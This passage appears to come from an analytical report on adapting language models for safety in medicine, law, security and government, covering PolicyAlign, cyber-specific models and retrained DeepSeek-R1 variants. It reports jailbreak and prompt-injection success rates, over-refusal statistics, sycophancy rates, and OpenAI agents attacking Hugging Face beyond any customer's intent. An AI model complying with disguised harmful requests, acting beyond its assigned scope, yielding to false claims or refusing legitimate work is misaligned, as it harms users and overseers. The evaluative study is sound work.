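Two paediatric pharmacists then label every case without seeing each other's labels. If they disagree about a case, the rule is probably unclear. They might also point out a problem that an engineer working alone could easily miss. Staff resuscitating a child often have to estimate the child's weight because they can't use a scale, so under the rule as written, the model would ask for a number that nobody has. The hospital therefore adds an exception for emergencies, in which the model uses the hospital's own table of estimated weights and labels the result as an estimate.

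Expert time is likely to be the largest expense. For HealthBench, a test built on 5,000 medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 scoring criteria. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), which tests models on high-risk medical questions, used experts only to select the material and check its safety. A hospital with two available pharmacists would have to limit their role in a similar way.

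Training can use either examples of correct answers or preferences between two answers. With preferences, if the prompt omits the patient's weight, the preferred answer is to ask for it and the rejected answer is to recommend 300 mg. If the prompt includes the weight, the preferred answer is to recommend 210 mg and the rejected answer is to ask for the weight anyway. Preferences suit a rule like this because the two answers can be equally fluent and differ only in whether they follow the rule. Examples are simpler to start with, and the same cases can be used for both methods.

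Finally, the hospital measures both kinds of error. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, express the goal as two conditions:

P(safe answer | harmful request) ≥ 1 − ε

P(safe and helpful answer | legitimate request) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε and δ are the small shares of failures that the organisation will tolerate. For the dosing rule, the first condition has to cover requests without a usable weight, even though the nurse means no harm. If the adapted model states a dose in 6 of 200 such requests, its violation rate is 3 per cent. If it needlessly asks for a weight in 20 of 200 complete requests, its over-refusal rate is 10 per cent. A model that always asked for a weight would never violate the rule but would be useless, so the hospital should set both limits before training.

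### A test built on medical ethics

MedSafetyBench, which Han and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to base a safety test on a professional code. According to Wu and colleagues, it defines medical safety by the American Medical Association's principles and covers risks to personal and public health, patient safety and human rights. The tester sends the model harmful medical requests, and a second language model scores each answer from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more harmful answers. Chhabra and colleagues took their medical test from MedSafetyBench, and they also cite the paper as an example of repairing a model with further preference training.

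Every request in the test is harmful, so the test measures only whether a model refuses to take part in unethical medicine. A model could get a perfect score and still guess children's weights. A hospital therefore also needs a set of ordinary questions to which a careless answer would be dangerous.

### Training directly from a policy

A hospital with written rules still needs hundreds of good answers to train a model on. Wu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, developed PolicyAlign so that people don't have to write those answers. The method works because a model usually behaves more safely when the policy is in its prompt. The researchers make two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher is given the policy with each request, while the student is given only the request. Training then teaches the student to answer as if it had been given the policy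 too.

1. A strong language model, such as GPT-5.4, reads the policy and writes requests that would violate it.
2. Both copies answer each request. The software computes a score, s(x) = ℓ(y_S | x) − ℓ(y_T | x), and keeps the requests with the highest scores. Here y_S is the student's answer, y_T is the teacher's, and ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the student assigns to an answer.
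3. The student answers the selected requests again. At each token, the software compares the two copies' predictions for the next one and adjusts the student to reduce the total difference:

L = Σ_t KL(π_S(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_T(· | x, C, y_<t))

C is the policy, y_<t is the answer up to that point, and π_S and π_T are the student's and the teacher's predictions.

Suppose the student typically gives the tokens of its own answer a probability of 0.8 and those of the teacher's answer 0.2. The score is then ln 0.8 − ln 0.2 ≈ 1.39, so the policy would change the student's behaviour considerably and the request is worth training on. If the two probabilities are equal, the score is zero. Selecting requests this way instead of at random raised the share of jailbreaks the model resisted from 74.1 to 87.6 per cent on one test and from 72.0 to 84.2 per cent on another.

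The loss uses the same KL measure that the previous section used to keep a model close to its original version, but here it moves the model towards a version of itself that was given the policy. Because the model trains on its own answers, the training corrects mistakes it actually makes. Training a model with 7 billion parameters took about 10 GPU hours.

For the tests in specific fields, the researchers rewrote three professional codes as instructions and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each. GPT-4o scored the answers to harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5.

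| Field | Source of the policy | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | American Medical Association | MedSafetyBench | 1.75 | 1.10 |
| Law | American Bar Association | GUARDSET-X | 3.94 | 2.08 |
| Finance | CFA Institute | GUARDSET-X | 4.29 | 2.21 |
| Finance | CFA Institute | TRIDENT | 1.93 | 1.13 |

The model also kept most of its knowledge. It answered 57.3 per cent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent before training and 46.0 per cent after ordinary supervised fine-tuning on safe answers. In finance, it complied with 99.3 per cent of legitimate requests, compared with 85.6 per cent for the supervised version.

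These are good results for an inexpensive method, but scores above 2 in law and finance still show a lot of harm. An average of 2.08 could mean that most answers were slightly harmful, or that most were harmless and about a quarter were as bad as possible. The second case would be a much more serious problem for a law firm. The method's developers ran the tests, using one fairly small model and single requests instead of conversations. Over-refusal did increase on a general test of harmless requests that look harmful, with compliance falling from 94.4 to 88.8 per cent.

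It is also worth asking whether a hospital needs to train anything, since it could simply leave the policy in the prompt. Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches using a general safety policy. These are the average attack success rates on four tests:

| Model | No policy | Policy in the prompt | PolicyAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.5% | 19.3% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 23.9% | 7.5% | 3.0% |

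The prompt achieved about half of PolicyAlign's improvement with the smaller model and nearly four fifths with the larger one. Training may therefore add less as models get better at following instructions, though two models are too few to establish that. The prompt made the larger model more cautious than training did. The model complied with 82.4 per cent of the harmless requests when prompted, compared with 90.4 per cent when trained. However, staff can edit a prompt in a minute when a rule changes. A hospital should probably measure how well the prompt works before training a model.

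PolicyAlign would also need some changes to teach the dosing rule. Its first step generates requests that violate a policy, but a nurse who forgets to mention a patient's weight isn't violating one. The hospital could instead have that step generate ordinary questions whose answers should change because of the policy, and the scoring step would then pick the most useful ones. Wu and colleagues did not test this.

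Someone also has to decide which parts of a professional code should apply to a model. The legal policy in these experiments included rules on reasonable fees, and the financial policy included rules on the proper use of CFA titles. These rules have little relevance to an assistant that charges no fees and holds no qualifications. A hospital outside the United States would need to start with its own country's rules. Wu and colleagues warn that a model trained on an incomplete, outdated or biased policy may have the same flaws.

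### Adding precautions to the training examples

In some fields, the material a model needs to learn can also make it less safe. A security team may want a model that understands malware, but training it on descriptions of attacks can teach it to help attackers.

In *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) of the University of Kent fine-tuned four open-weight models on 54,928 pairs of instructions and responses about malware, phishing and other attacks. The responses described the attacks step by step but contained no working harmful code. The researchers then rewrote the dataset, keeping the technical content and adding warnings about misuse, statements about the law and responsible disclosure, and an explanation of how defenders use the information. They trained fresh copies of the four models on this version.

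An automated attack tool called garak ran 14,395 tests in seven categories. The table shows how often Mistral 7B failed, averaged over five runs:

| Category | Original model | After the original data | After the rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 9.1% | 68.7% | 6.3% |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 16.7% | 58.9% | 12.6% |
| Data and model poisoning | 12.4% | 71.8% | 11.9% |
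| Improper output handling | 8.9% | 50.1% | 5.4% |
| Excessive agency | 14.2% | 63.6% | 10.5% |
| Embedding weaknesses | 21.1% | 64.5% | 7.3% |
| Misinformation | 16.0% | 74.6% | 20.8% |

The other three models followed the same pattern. The result fits the insecure-code experiments described earlier, in which the same flawed code did much less damage when the user had requested it for a security course. The stated purpose of the material seems to have mattered a great deal in both cases. But the Kent study doesn't show that it was the only cause, because the rewritten responses also contained explicit warnings that the model could copy.

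The researchers conclude that rewriting preserves a model's technical usefulness. But they report only failure rates and running times for the rewritten versions, not security skills or over-refusal. A model that attached a warning to everything, or refused more often, might get similar scores. Some category names are also broader than what the tests cover. Excessive agency, for example, is measured with 60 tests of whether the model can be led into repeating certain code injections.

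The models that the researchers first tried for rewriting the data either refused to process the material or were impractical at that scale. The researchers instead ran DeepSeek-R1 on their own machines, partly because it had fewer safeguards. An organisation may therefore need a fairly permissive model to make its training data safer.

Misinformation was the exception to the recovery, as the failure rate in all four models stayed above that of the original, at 19.0 to 22.4 per cent compared with 14.9 to 17.6 per cent. The tests in this category included false claims and requests that could lead the model to invent software packages. A warning about misuse doesn't help a model recognise when it lacks information.

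### Training a model to say that it lacks the facts

A model abstains when it declines to answer because it lacks the necessary facts, ideally listing the missing ones. A fact can be missing from the request, like the child's weight, or from what the model learned in training, like the side effects of a drug released later. The dosing rule covers only facts missing from the request.

Ordinary fine-tuning tends to discourage abstention. A dataset of questions and complete answers contains hardly any examples of admitting ignorance, and a test that counts only correct answers rewards guessing. To see why, suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns on average:

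p − k(1 − p)

This is positive only if p > k/(1 + k). Guessing is always worthwhile when there is no penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right.

An organisation can build the training data from the model's own mistakes:

1. Collect several thousand questions with verified answers, and ask the base model each one ten times.
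2. If the model is right nearly every time, keep the verified answer as the training example.
3. If it is often wrong, replace the answer with one that admits the gap and names a place to look, such as the hospital's list of approved medicines.
4. Add pairs of requests that differ in one necessary fact, such as a dosing question with and without the weight.
5. Train the model, then test it on new questions and count the correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

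The third step needs particular care because training the model to state verified answers to questions it can't otherwise answer might teach it those answers, but could also teach it to sound certain when it is guessing. The resulting dataset suits only one base model, because another model will have different gaps in its knowledge. If the assistant uses retrieval, the organisation should include the retrieved documents during these steps, so that the model learns to abstain only when the documents don't contain the answer either.

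Suppose a legal assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 850 right and 150 wrong. After training, it abstains on 200 of them, answers 760 correctly and gets 40 wrong. The training has removed 110 wrong answers, but also 90 correct ones. It is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 0.8 times (90/110) as much harm as a correct one does good. A missed court deadline can lose a case, so the training would easily be worthwhile for a law firm. For an assistant that suggests search terms to a librarian, the original model might be better.

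In medicine and law, abstention can prevent more harm than refusing malicious requests because honest users far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a hospital's staff ask 10,000 questions a month, of which 5 are malicious and 500 lack an important fact. Complying with every malicious request would produce 5 harmful answers, while guessing in only a fifth of the incomplete cases would produce 100 unreliable ones. A nurse who asks for a dose intends to use it and may have no reason to suspect that the model assumed the patient's weight. The same is true of a lawyer who asks about a limitation period without naming the jurisdiction.

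The comparison depends on who uses the system and how bad the worst request could be. A public chatbot attracts more malicious users than a hospital's internal assistant, and a single answer that helped someone make a pathogen could do more harm than thousands of doubtful doses. Abstaining too often can also do harm, since busy staff who are repeatedly asked for a patient's weight may type in a guess.

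### Specialist models that refuse less

Models can also be too strict for some professionals, whose legitimate work looks like an attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security staff face high refusal rates across the leading models, as Hugging Face did when it tried to analyse a break-in to its own systems.

OpenAI has responded by training separate models that refuse less and restricting who can use them. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less often in security work. It can also help analysts examine compiled software for malware without the source code. OpenAI offered it first to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

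A successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, followed in May. OpenAI trained it mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, according to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). In that page's example of how the access levels differ, a user asked for a program exploiting a published flaw. The standard model declined and offered defensive help, GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the program but would not run it against a live target, and GPT-5.5-Cyber ran it.

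The next version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, came out in August. OpenAI measured how often each model completed advanced requests, such as getting round a login or chaining several exploits together. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the results (Daybreak is the company's programme for defenders):

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with all safeguards | 1.5% |
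| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the external filters | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol made almost no difference on these requests, so nearly all of the refusals must have come from the model's own training. OpenAI had to change the weights to change that behaviour. However, the specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports.

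GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, 2026, is the newest model in the series. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped produce working exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI placed the model in the highest category of its safety framework and initially limited access to selected customers.

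With these models, OpenAI relies on checks on the user for much of the protection that refusals provided before. It verifies customers' identities, monitors what they do, limits them to approved uses and has them attest that their work is authorised. Since September 2026, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, so a stolen password alone is not enough to get access. The company may also restrict customers who want none of their data kept, because it can't see how they use the models. A ministry that is legally barred from leaving its data with a provider might therefore be unable to get access. But OpenAI has made its general model, Astra, refuse a wider range of security requests from accounts that seem risky.

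The best argument for this arrangement is that the wording of a request doesn't show whether it is legitimate. A tester with a contract and a criminal may type the same words, and only the contract distinguishes them. If the same refusal rules applied to everyone, the model would either refuse legitimate testers or help criminals. Refusals also do little to stop attackers who have an alternative. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), some security researchers complain that limits on the programme's lower tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

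The main argument against giving vetted users a model that hardly refuses anything is that the access check can fail, leaving little else to prevent misuse. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI kept the first group of GPT-6 Cyber customers small because the model could make attacks much more powerful if the wrong people used it. If 5,000 people had access and criminals took over one account in a thousand each year, criminals would gain access through five accounts a year. A properly vetted employee can also use the model in ways the contract doesn't allow.

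Identity checks don't address the model's own behaviour either. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse, and its agents attacked Hugging Face without a malicious customer being involved. The company says that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set, and The Vanguard USA reports that the training included a simulation of that incident. This replaces one trained rule with another. The model no longer has to judge whether exploiting a system is acceptable in general, but it has to respect the limits of the job, and further training could weaken that rule too.

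On balance, restricted access seems justified for work that defenders can't do otherwise, provided that the operator can monitor use and withdraw access. Those conditions are hard to meet with downloaded weights. If a hospital trained a more permissive model for its toxicologists, who have good reason to ask about lethal doses, anyone who copied the file would have the model without the checks. The hospital could instead keep the permissive training in a separate LoRA file on its own server and load it only for the toxicologists' accounts. Everyone else would use the ordinary version, and a thief would need both the base model and the LoRA file to run the permissive one.

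## Cases of general models retrained to be safer

In 2025 three groups retrained the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, and each presented the result as an improvement. Perplexity and Microsoft each trained it to answer questions about Chinese politics that it used to refuse, while Huawei and Zhejiang University jointly trained it to refuse them more reliably. A fourth group, from Singapore, adapted a French model, mainly to improve its local knowledge.

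| Adapted model | Base model | What the developers wanted to change | Main training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1776 (Perplexity) | DeepSeek-R1 | Refusals on subjects censored in China | 40,000 prompts with new answers |
| MAI-DS-R1 (Microsoft) | DeepSeek-R1 | The same refusals, and weak protection against harmful requests | About 350,000 examples on blocked topics and 110,000 on safety |
| DeepSeek-R1-Safe (Huawei and Zhejiang University) | DeepSeek-R1 | Answers that break Chinese content rules or help with harmful acts | A safety dataset in Chinese and English, then reinforcement learning |
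| Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium (HTX and Mistral AI) | Mistral Medium 3.1 | Too little knowledge of Singapore's law, policies and languages | About 1.29 trillion tokens in five stages |

### What was wrong with DeepSeek-R1

R1 has 671 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek rates the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. It rates safety as much better when a separate risk control system is running, but the weights don't include that system, so anyone who downloads them starts from the moderate level. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1's reasoning ability can make its plans for explosives more workable if it is jailbroken, and that further fine-tuning could damage its protections.

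Outside testers judged R1 more harshly. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Cisco ran an automated jailbreaking program on 50 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and got past R1's refusals on all of them. CAISI's tests, described earlier, found that a later version was also easy to jailbreak.

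The other complaint was that R1 refused or deflected most questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors. *R1dacted* (2025) put 10,030 politically sensitive prompts to the six smaller models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers, and found that only a very small share of their answers were censored. An organisation content with a smaller model could therefore have avoided most of the problem without retraining. But when Zhang and colleagues gave the six models a Chinese test of recognising risky content, four scored lower than the models they were made from.

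### R1 1776

Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, released its version on February 18, 2025, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release*. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes the method:

1. Experts listed about 300 subjects that are censored in China.
2. Perplexity built a multilingual classifier to recognise text about them, used it to pick out 40,000 prompts, and dropped any that contained personal details.
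3. It produced a factual answer to each prompt, with reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on the results.

Human and AI judges then rated the answers to 1,000 sensitive prompts. The original model censored about 85 per cent of the answers, and the new model censored none. Scores on four general benchmarks barely changed, apart from a drop of about one point on a set of competition maths problems.

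Perplexity's model card for *R1 1776* describes the model's information as "unbiased, accurate, and factual". The company's evaluation measured only whether the model evaded the question or gave an overly sanitised reply, so a fluent answer with the wrong death toll could have passed. The card also reports no test of harmful requests. Microsoft later ran such a test, and also found a loss of ability that Perplexity's benchmarks had not shown. R1 solved 88.0 per cent of school maths problems in Chinese, while R1 1776 solved 79.6 per cent.

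### MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft's version followed two months later, and GitHub (2025) added it to its model catalogue on April 17. According to Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, who announced it for Microsoft, the team made the 350,000 examples on blocked topics by collecting keywords, turning each into several questions and translating these into other languages. R1 and internal Microsoft models then wrote the reasoning and the answers. The 110,000 safety examples came from Tulu 3, a public training dataset, and covered jailbreaks, harmful requests and other requests a model should decline.

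Like PolicyAlign, *RealSafe-R1* relies on the fact that a model often knows how to refuse but doesn't do so unprompted. It had R1 write 15,000 examples under explicit instructions on how to refuse, then trained the smaller R1 models on them. It reports that this training made the models more resistant to harmful requests and jailbreaks.

To test the political side, Microsoft collected about 3,300 prompts on blocked topics in 11 languages. R1 answered 30.7 per cent of them, R1 1776 answered 99.1 per cent and MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3 per cent. Microsoft also had an internal language model grade how relevant the answers were to the questions, on a scale from 0 to 4. R1 averaged 1.68, R1 1776 averaged 2.76 and MAI-DS-R1 averaged 3.62. As with Perplexity's test, nobody checked whether the answers were true.

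Microsoft tested how the model handled harmful requests with 320 queries from HarmBench and used a public classifier to judge the answers. Microsoft's model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, gives only percentages. The whole numbers below match those percentages and add up to 320.

| Kind of request | Queries | Failures, R1 | Failures, R1 1776 | Failures, MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 80 | 60 | 63 | 21 |
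| Misinformation | 54 | 27 | 35 | 17 |
| Illegal activities | 53 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Cybercrime | 52 | 27 | 26 | 20 |
| Chemical and biological | 42 | 15 | 18 | 6 |
| Harassment | 21 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Other harmful content | 18 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **All** | **320** | **141 (44.1%)** | **154 (48.1%)** | **67 (20.9%)** |

Microsoft's headline is that it more than halved the attack success rate, and that is correct. However, 39 of the 74 failures it avoided were copyright requests, such as one for the lyrics of a Billy Joel song. Without the copyright queries, the comparison is:

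- R1: (141 − 60) / (320 − 80) = 81/240 = 33.8%
- MAI-DS-R1: (67 − 21) / (320 − 80) = 46/240 = 19.2%

That is a reduction of 43 per cent instead of 53. It is still a good result, and some of the improvement is on requests that matter a great deal. When asked for a romance scam script, R1 and R1 1776 both wrote one and labelled it educational, while MAI-DS-R1 refused. But a hospital or ministry that reads "more than half" probably doesn't expect the figure to include song lyrics.

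The gain on cybercrime was much smaller. MAI-DS-R1 still failed on 20 of 52 queries, compared with 27 for the original model, and a difference of seven on so few queries could be largely due to chance. On illegal activities, failures fell from ten to one. Because results varied this much by category, the overall rate would be of little use to an agency worried about hackers.

Microsoft scored the model's written reasoning separately from its answer, because a model can work out harmful content in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer. The rate of harmful content in the reasoning fell from 39.4 to 13.4 per cent. Users who see only the final answer are less exposed to this content, but many programs also display or store the reasoning.

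Perplexity's R1 1776 works as a rough control for Microsoft's experiment. Perplexity also trained R1 to answer political questions, apparently without adding safety examples, and its model failed on 154 of the 320 queries, 13 more than the original. Chance could explain a gap that small. Training a model to answer political questions therefore seems to have little effect on its other refusals, and most of Microsoft's improvement presumably came from the 110,000 safety examples. Microsoft could have tested this by training a separate version on each dataset, but it reported results only for the two combined.

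It also reported no test with jailbreaks like Cisco's, on which R1 had done worst, and it did not measure over-refusal, which adding 110,000 safety examples could easily cause. General ability held up well, with scores on most benchmarks within a point or two of R1's. One coding score rose from 53.1 to 63.2 per cent, though that test's limit on answer length may have favoured a model that reasons more briefly.

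Microsoft excludes the fields that would most need a safer model. The card's out-of-scope uses include medical advice, legal advice, safety-critical systems, and decisions affecting finances, security or personal well-being. The benefits agency's caseworkers decide whether people receive money, so its assistant would at least come close to the last category. A hospital could train MAI-DS-R1 further on its own material, but that kind of fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and Microsoft did not test how well the model's new refusals survive it.

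The model also didn't last long as a service. OpenRouter passes users' requests to the companies that run models, and its page *MAI DS R1* has listed no provider since December 12, 2025, less than eight months after the release. A hospital that had downloaded the weights could keep using them.

### DeepSeek-R1-Safe

Chinese regulators require AI models to reflect "socialist values" before companies release them to the public. In September 2025, Huawei announced a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained with those rules in mind. Huawei developed it with Zhejiang University on 1,000 of its own Ascend chips, apparently without DeepSeek's involvement, according to The Standard's *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring*.

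*DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, written by the model's developers at Zhejiang University and Huawei, describes four steps. They first built a safety dataset in Chinese and English, based on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values", in which each example has a safe answer and the reasoning behind it. They then ran supervised training with safety constraints, followed by reinforcement learning, and evaluated the result for safety and general ability. They published the weights, but running them takes at least eight Huawei servers.

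In its announcement, Huawei calls the model "nearly 100 percent successful" against common harms, including toxic speech, politically sensitive content and incitement to illegal activities. The success rate dropped to 40 per cent when testers disguised the requests with role play, invented scenarios or coded text. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*, adds that the near-100 per cent figure covers 14 types of threat and that the rate for disguised requests was slightly above 40 per cent. Huawei puts the overall rate at 83 per cent and the loss of general ability at under 1 per cent.

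The overall rate depends heavily on the mix of direct and disguised requests. If it is an average over all requests, about 72 per cent of them must have been direct, since 0.72 × 100 + 0.28 × 40 ≈ 83. With equal numbers of each, the same model would have scored 70 per cent. A determined user will disguise a request once the direct version fails, so the 40 per cent rate for disguised requests is the better guide to how the model would withstand such a user.

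Huawei also says that its model beat the original R1 and a large Qwen model by 8 to 15 per cent. If these are percentage points, R1 scored between 68 and 75 on the same test. The improvement is real but modest. It is hard to interpret further because the developers' description has no table of results and Huawei's summary doesn't separate political requests from the rest.

### One answer, two scores

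Calling a model "safer" means little without stating the policy it is supposed to follow. Microsoft counts an accurate summary of what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a success for MAI-DS-R1, while Huawei counts the same summary as a failure for DeepSeek-R1-Safe.

The effect on test scores can be large. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 requests, 300 are political and 700 concern harms that policies P and Q both forbid. The model should answer the political requests under policy P and refuse them under policy Q. Model A answers 99 per cent of the political requests and refuses 80 per cent of the harmful ones. For model B, the figures are 1 per cent and 90 per cent.

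| | Correct under P | Correct under Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 297 + 560 = 857 (85.7%) | 3 + 560 = 563 (56.3%) |
| Model B | 3 + 630 = 633 (63.3%) | 297 + 630 = 927 (92.7%) |

Supporters of P would call A much safer because the political requests outweigh all the others, even though B does better on every kind of harm that both sides want to prevent.

Huawei's policy of refusing to discuss a massacre seems to be censorship labelled as "safety". That judgement doesn't help interpret a test score, however, because the score only measures how often a model did what the testers wanted. The same is true of choices that attract less attention. More than half of Microsoft's improvement came from a view about copyright that a library might share but a musicologist might dislike.

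Microsoft's and Huawei's policies overlap. In its model card, Microsoft forbids using its model for hate speech, harassment, violence, illegal content and violations of privacy or intellectual property. Huawei's list includes toxic speech and incitement to crime. Both developers presumably also want their models to refuse requests for help with fraud or chemical weapons. The two models could be compared fairly on these harms, but such a comparison is hard to find. Microsoft ran its tests five months before Huawei's model came out, and Huawei named R1 and Qwen as its model's rivals.

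The closest substitute comes from another retrained R1, published in March 2025 by Zhang and colleagues at the telecoms company China Unicom and also called DeepSeek-R1-Safe. An engineer could easily install the wrong one, so the agency's bill of materials should give the developer's name and the file's hash. The team fine-tuned every weight of R1 and six smaller related models on about 50,000 safety and reasoning examples, and reported results by category on a Chinese safety test.

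The full-size model's accuracy at recognising risky content rose by 20 points overall. The biggest rise, 72 points, was for "inciting separatism", a category that many other countries would define very differently or not use at all. But refusals of sexist requests also rose by 69 points, and harmful answers fell most in the category of promoting terrorism. Training for Chinese rules therefore seems to have improved the model's handling of content that Microsoft would also consider harmful.

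The average gains across all seven models were smaller. Refusals rose by 8.4 points (printed as 18.39 in the text, evidently a misprint), from 60.5 to 68.9 per cent, and harmful answers fell from 2.8 to 1.3 per cent. Harmful answers were already rare on this test, so there was little room to improve.

Even categories with the same name can cover different requests. "Incitement to illegal activities" depends on local law, and organising a protest is legal in some countries and a crime in others. An organisation comparing retrained models should therefore check the individual test requests rather than rely on category names. It can mark each request with what its own policy requires, discard those on which it disagrees with the testers, and recalculate the scores from the rest. Neither Microsoft's policy nor Huawei's is likely to fit an agency in a third country exactly, and Microsoft warns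 that its model's political answers could conflict with local law.

### Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium

Singapore's Home Team Science and Technology Agency (HTX), part of the Ministry of Home Affairs, serves the police, the fire service and the prisons, among others. In May 2026, HTX and the French company Mistral AI presented Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium, a model with 123 billion parameters that handles text and images. The developers needed a model that could answer questions about Singapore's laws and institutions without looking anything up, because it will run on machines cut off from the internet. They had no particular complaint about the safety of the base model, Mistral Medium 3.1.

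The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes five stages of training:

| Stage | Tokens | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 1 trillion | Regional languages and knowledge of Singapore |
| Long-context training | 250 billion | Handling up to 131,072 tokens at once, up from 4,096 |
| Instruction tuning | About 16 billion | Acting as an assistant, partly by imitating the larger Mistral Large 3 |
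| Domain training | About 22 billion | Local images, law and government policy |
| Preference training | 5 billion | Helpfulness, clarity and avoiding harm |

(These are the figures behind the national laboratory in the earlier example of the EU's computing threshold.)

To keep the model from forgetting what it knew, the team used replay, mixing some of the original pretraining data into the new data so that the model had to keep predicting the old material well while it learned the new. Replay made up about 10 per cent of the instruction tuning data, where one of its stated purposes was to retain safety. HTX could do this because Mistral was a partner. Most organisations that download an open-weight model don't have its original data and would have to substitute general text.

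The domain training improved the model's knowledge of local law. Its score on questions about Singapore's statutes rose from 0.767 to 0.864, which means about 42 per cent fewer errors. On government policy it rose from 0.837 to 0.927. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, the best of the five other models tested, scored 0.614 on law. However, the 0.767 baseline is Phoenix after instruction tuning, when it had already trained on more than a trillion tokens. The team didn't publish a score for Mistral Medium 3.1 on these questions, so the full effect of the adaptation is unknown. The team also tested every model without a search system. That suits HTX's isolated machines, but even those could hold a searchable copy of the statutes, and a cheaper model with such a copy might do just as well.

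In another test, Phoenix had to recite statutes word for word and scored 0.619. The developers explain that even a small paraphrase can change what a law means, yet the score they report compares only the sets of words in the two texts. "The landlord must notify the tenant" and "The tenant must notify the landlord" contain the same words, so one would count as a perfect recital of the other. The team uses a stricter measure that accounts for word order in further training, but didn't publish the results.

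HTX started its safety testing from a policy document that it wrote with the people responsible for the areas concerned. The document sets out how the model should behave in Singapore's legal and institutional setting, and the team kept it in mind when generating local test cases. Writing the policy first is good practice because it defines "safe" before testing begins. However, the report doesn't reproduce the document, so outsiders can't check the results against it.

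The main results were:

- **Harmful image tasks:** the model refused 97.6 per cent, including requests that claimed professional authority or applied emotional pressure.
- **Prompt injection:** 6 per cent of attempts to override the model's instructions succeeded.
- **Leaking its own instructions:** 8 per cent of attempts succeeded.
- **Sycophancy:** the model gave way in 28.5 per cent of cases, averaged over two tests, one in which users insisted on something false and one in which they described delusions.

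The first figure is impressive, although the team reports no matching test of how often the model refuses harmless image tasks. A six per cent success rate still gives someone who can send ten independent attacks of that quality a 46 per cent chance that at least one works (1 − 0.94^10). The sycophancy rate is the most worrying for a government, because the model may well agree with an official who drafts a policy on a mistaken assumption and defends it when challenged.

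The results on abstention deserve a closer look too. The team mixed questions that the model couldn't possibly answer, such as those needing live data, with ordinary ones. It calls the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined *prudence*, and combines this with the rate of needless refusals:

honesty = (prudence + (1 − needless refusals)) / 2

Phoenix scored 0.736 for prudence and 0.869 for honesty. By this formula, it must have refused practically no answerable questions. (With no needless refusals, honesty would be 0.868, so the excess is probably rounding.) But it also tried to answer about 26 per cent of the unanswerable ones. The developers say that Phoenix is meant for settings where inventing an answer is strictly worse than refusing, and by that standard it refuses too rarely. The honesty score doesn't reflect this because it gives both errors equal weight.

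The developers claim in their summary that they adapted the model "with minimal degradation to broad-spectrum intelligence and alignment". An appendix mostly supports the claim about intelligence. After instruction tuning, Phoenix scores about the same as Mistral Medium 3.1 or slightly higher on general knowledge and coding. Translation from English into Tamil improved from 27.7 to 36.8 on a standard scale. The main exception is a test of mathematical reasoning with images, where the score fell from 0.738 to 0.661.

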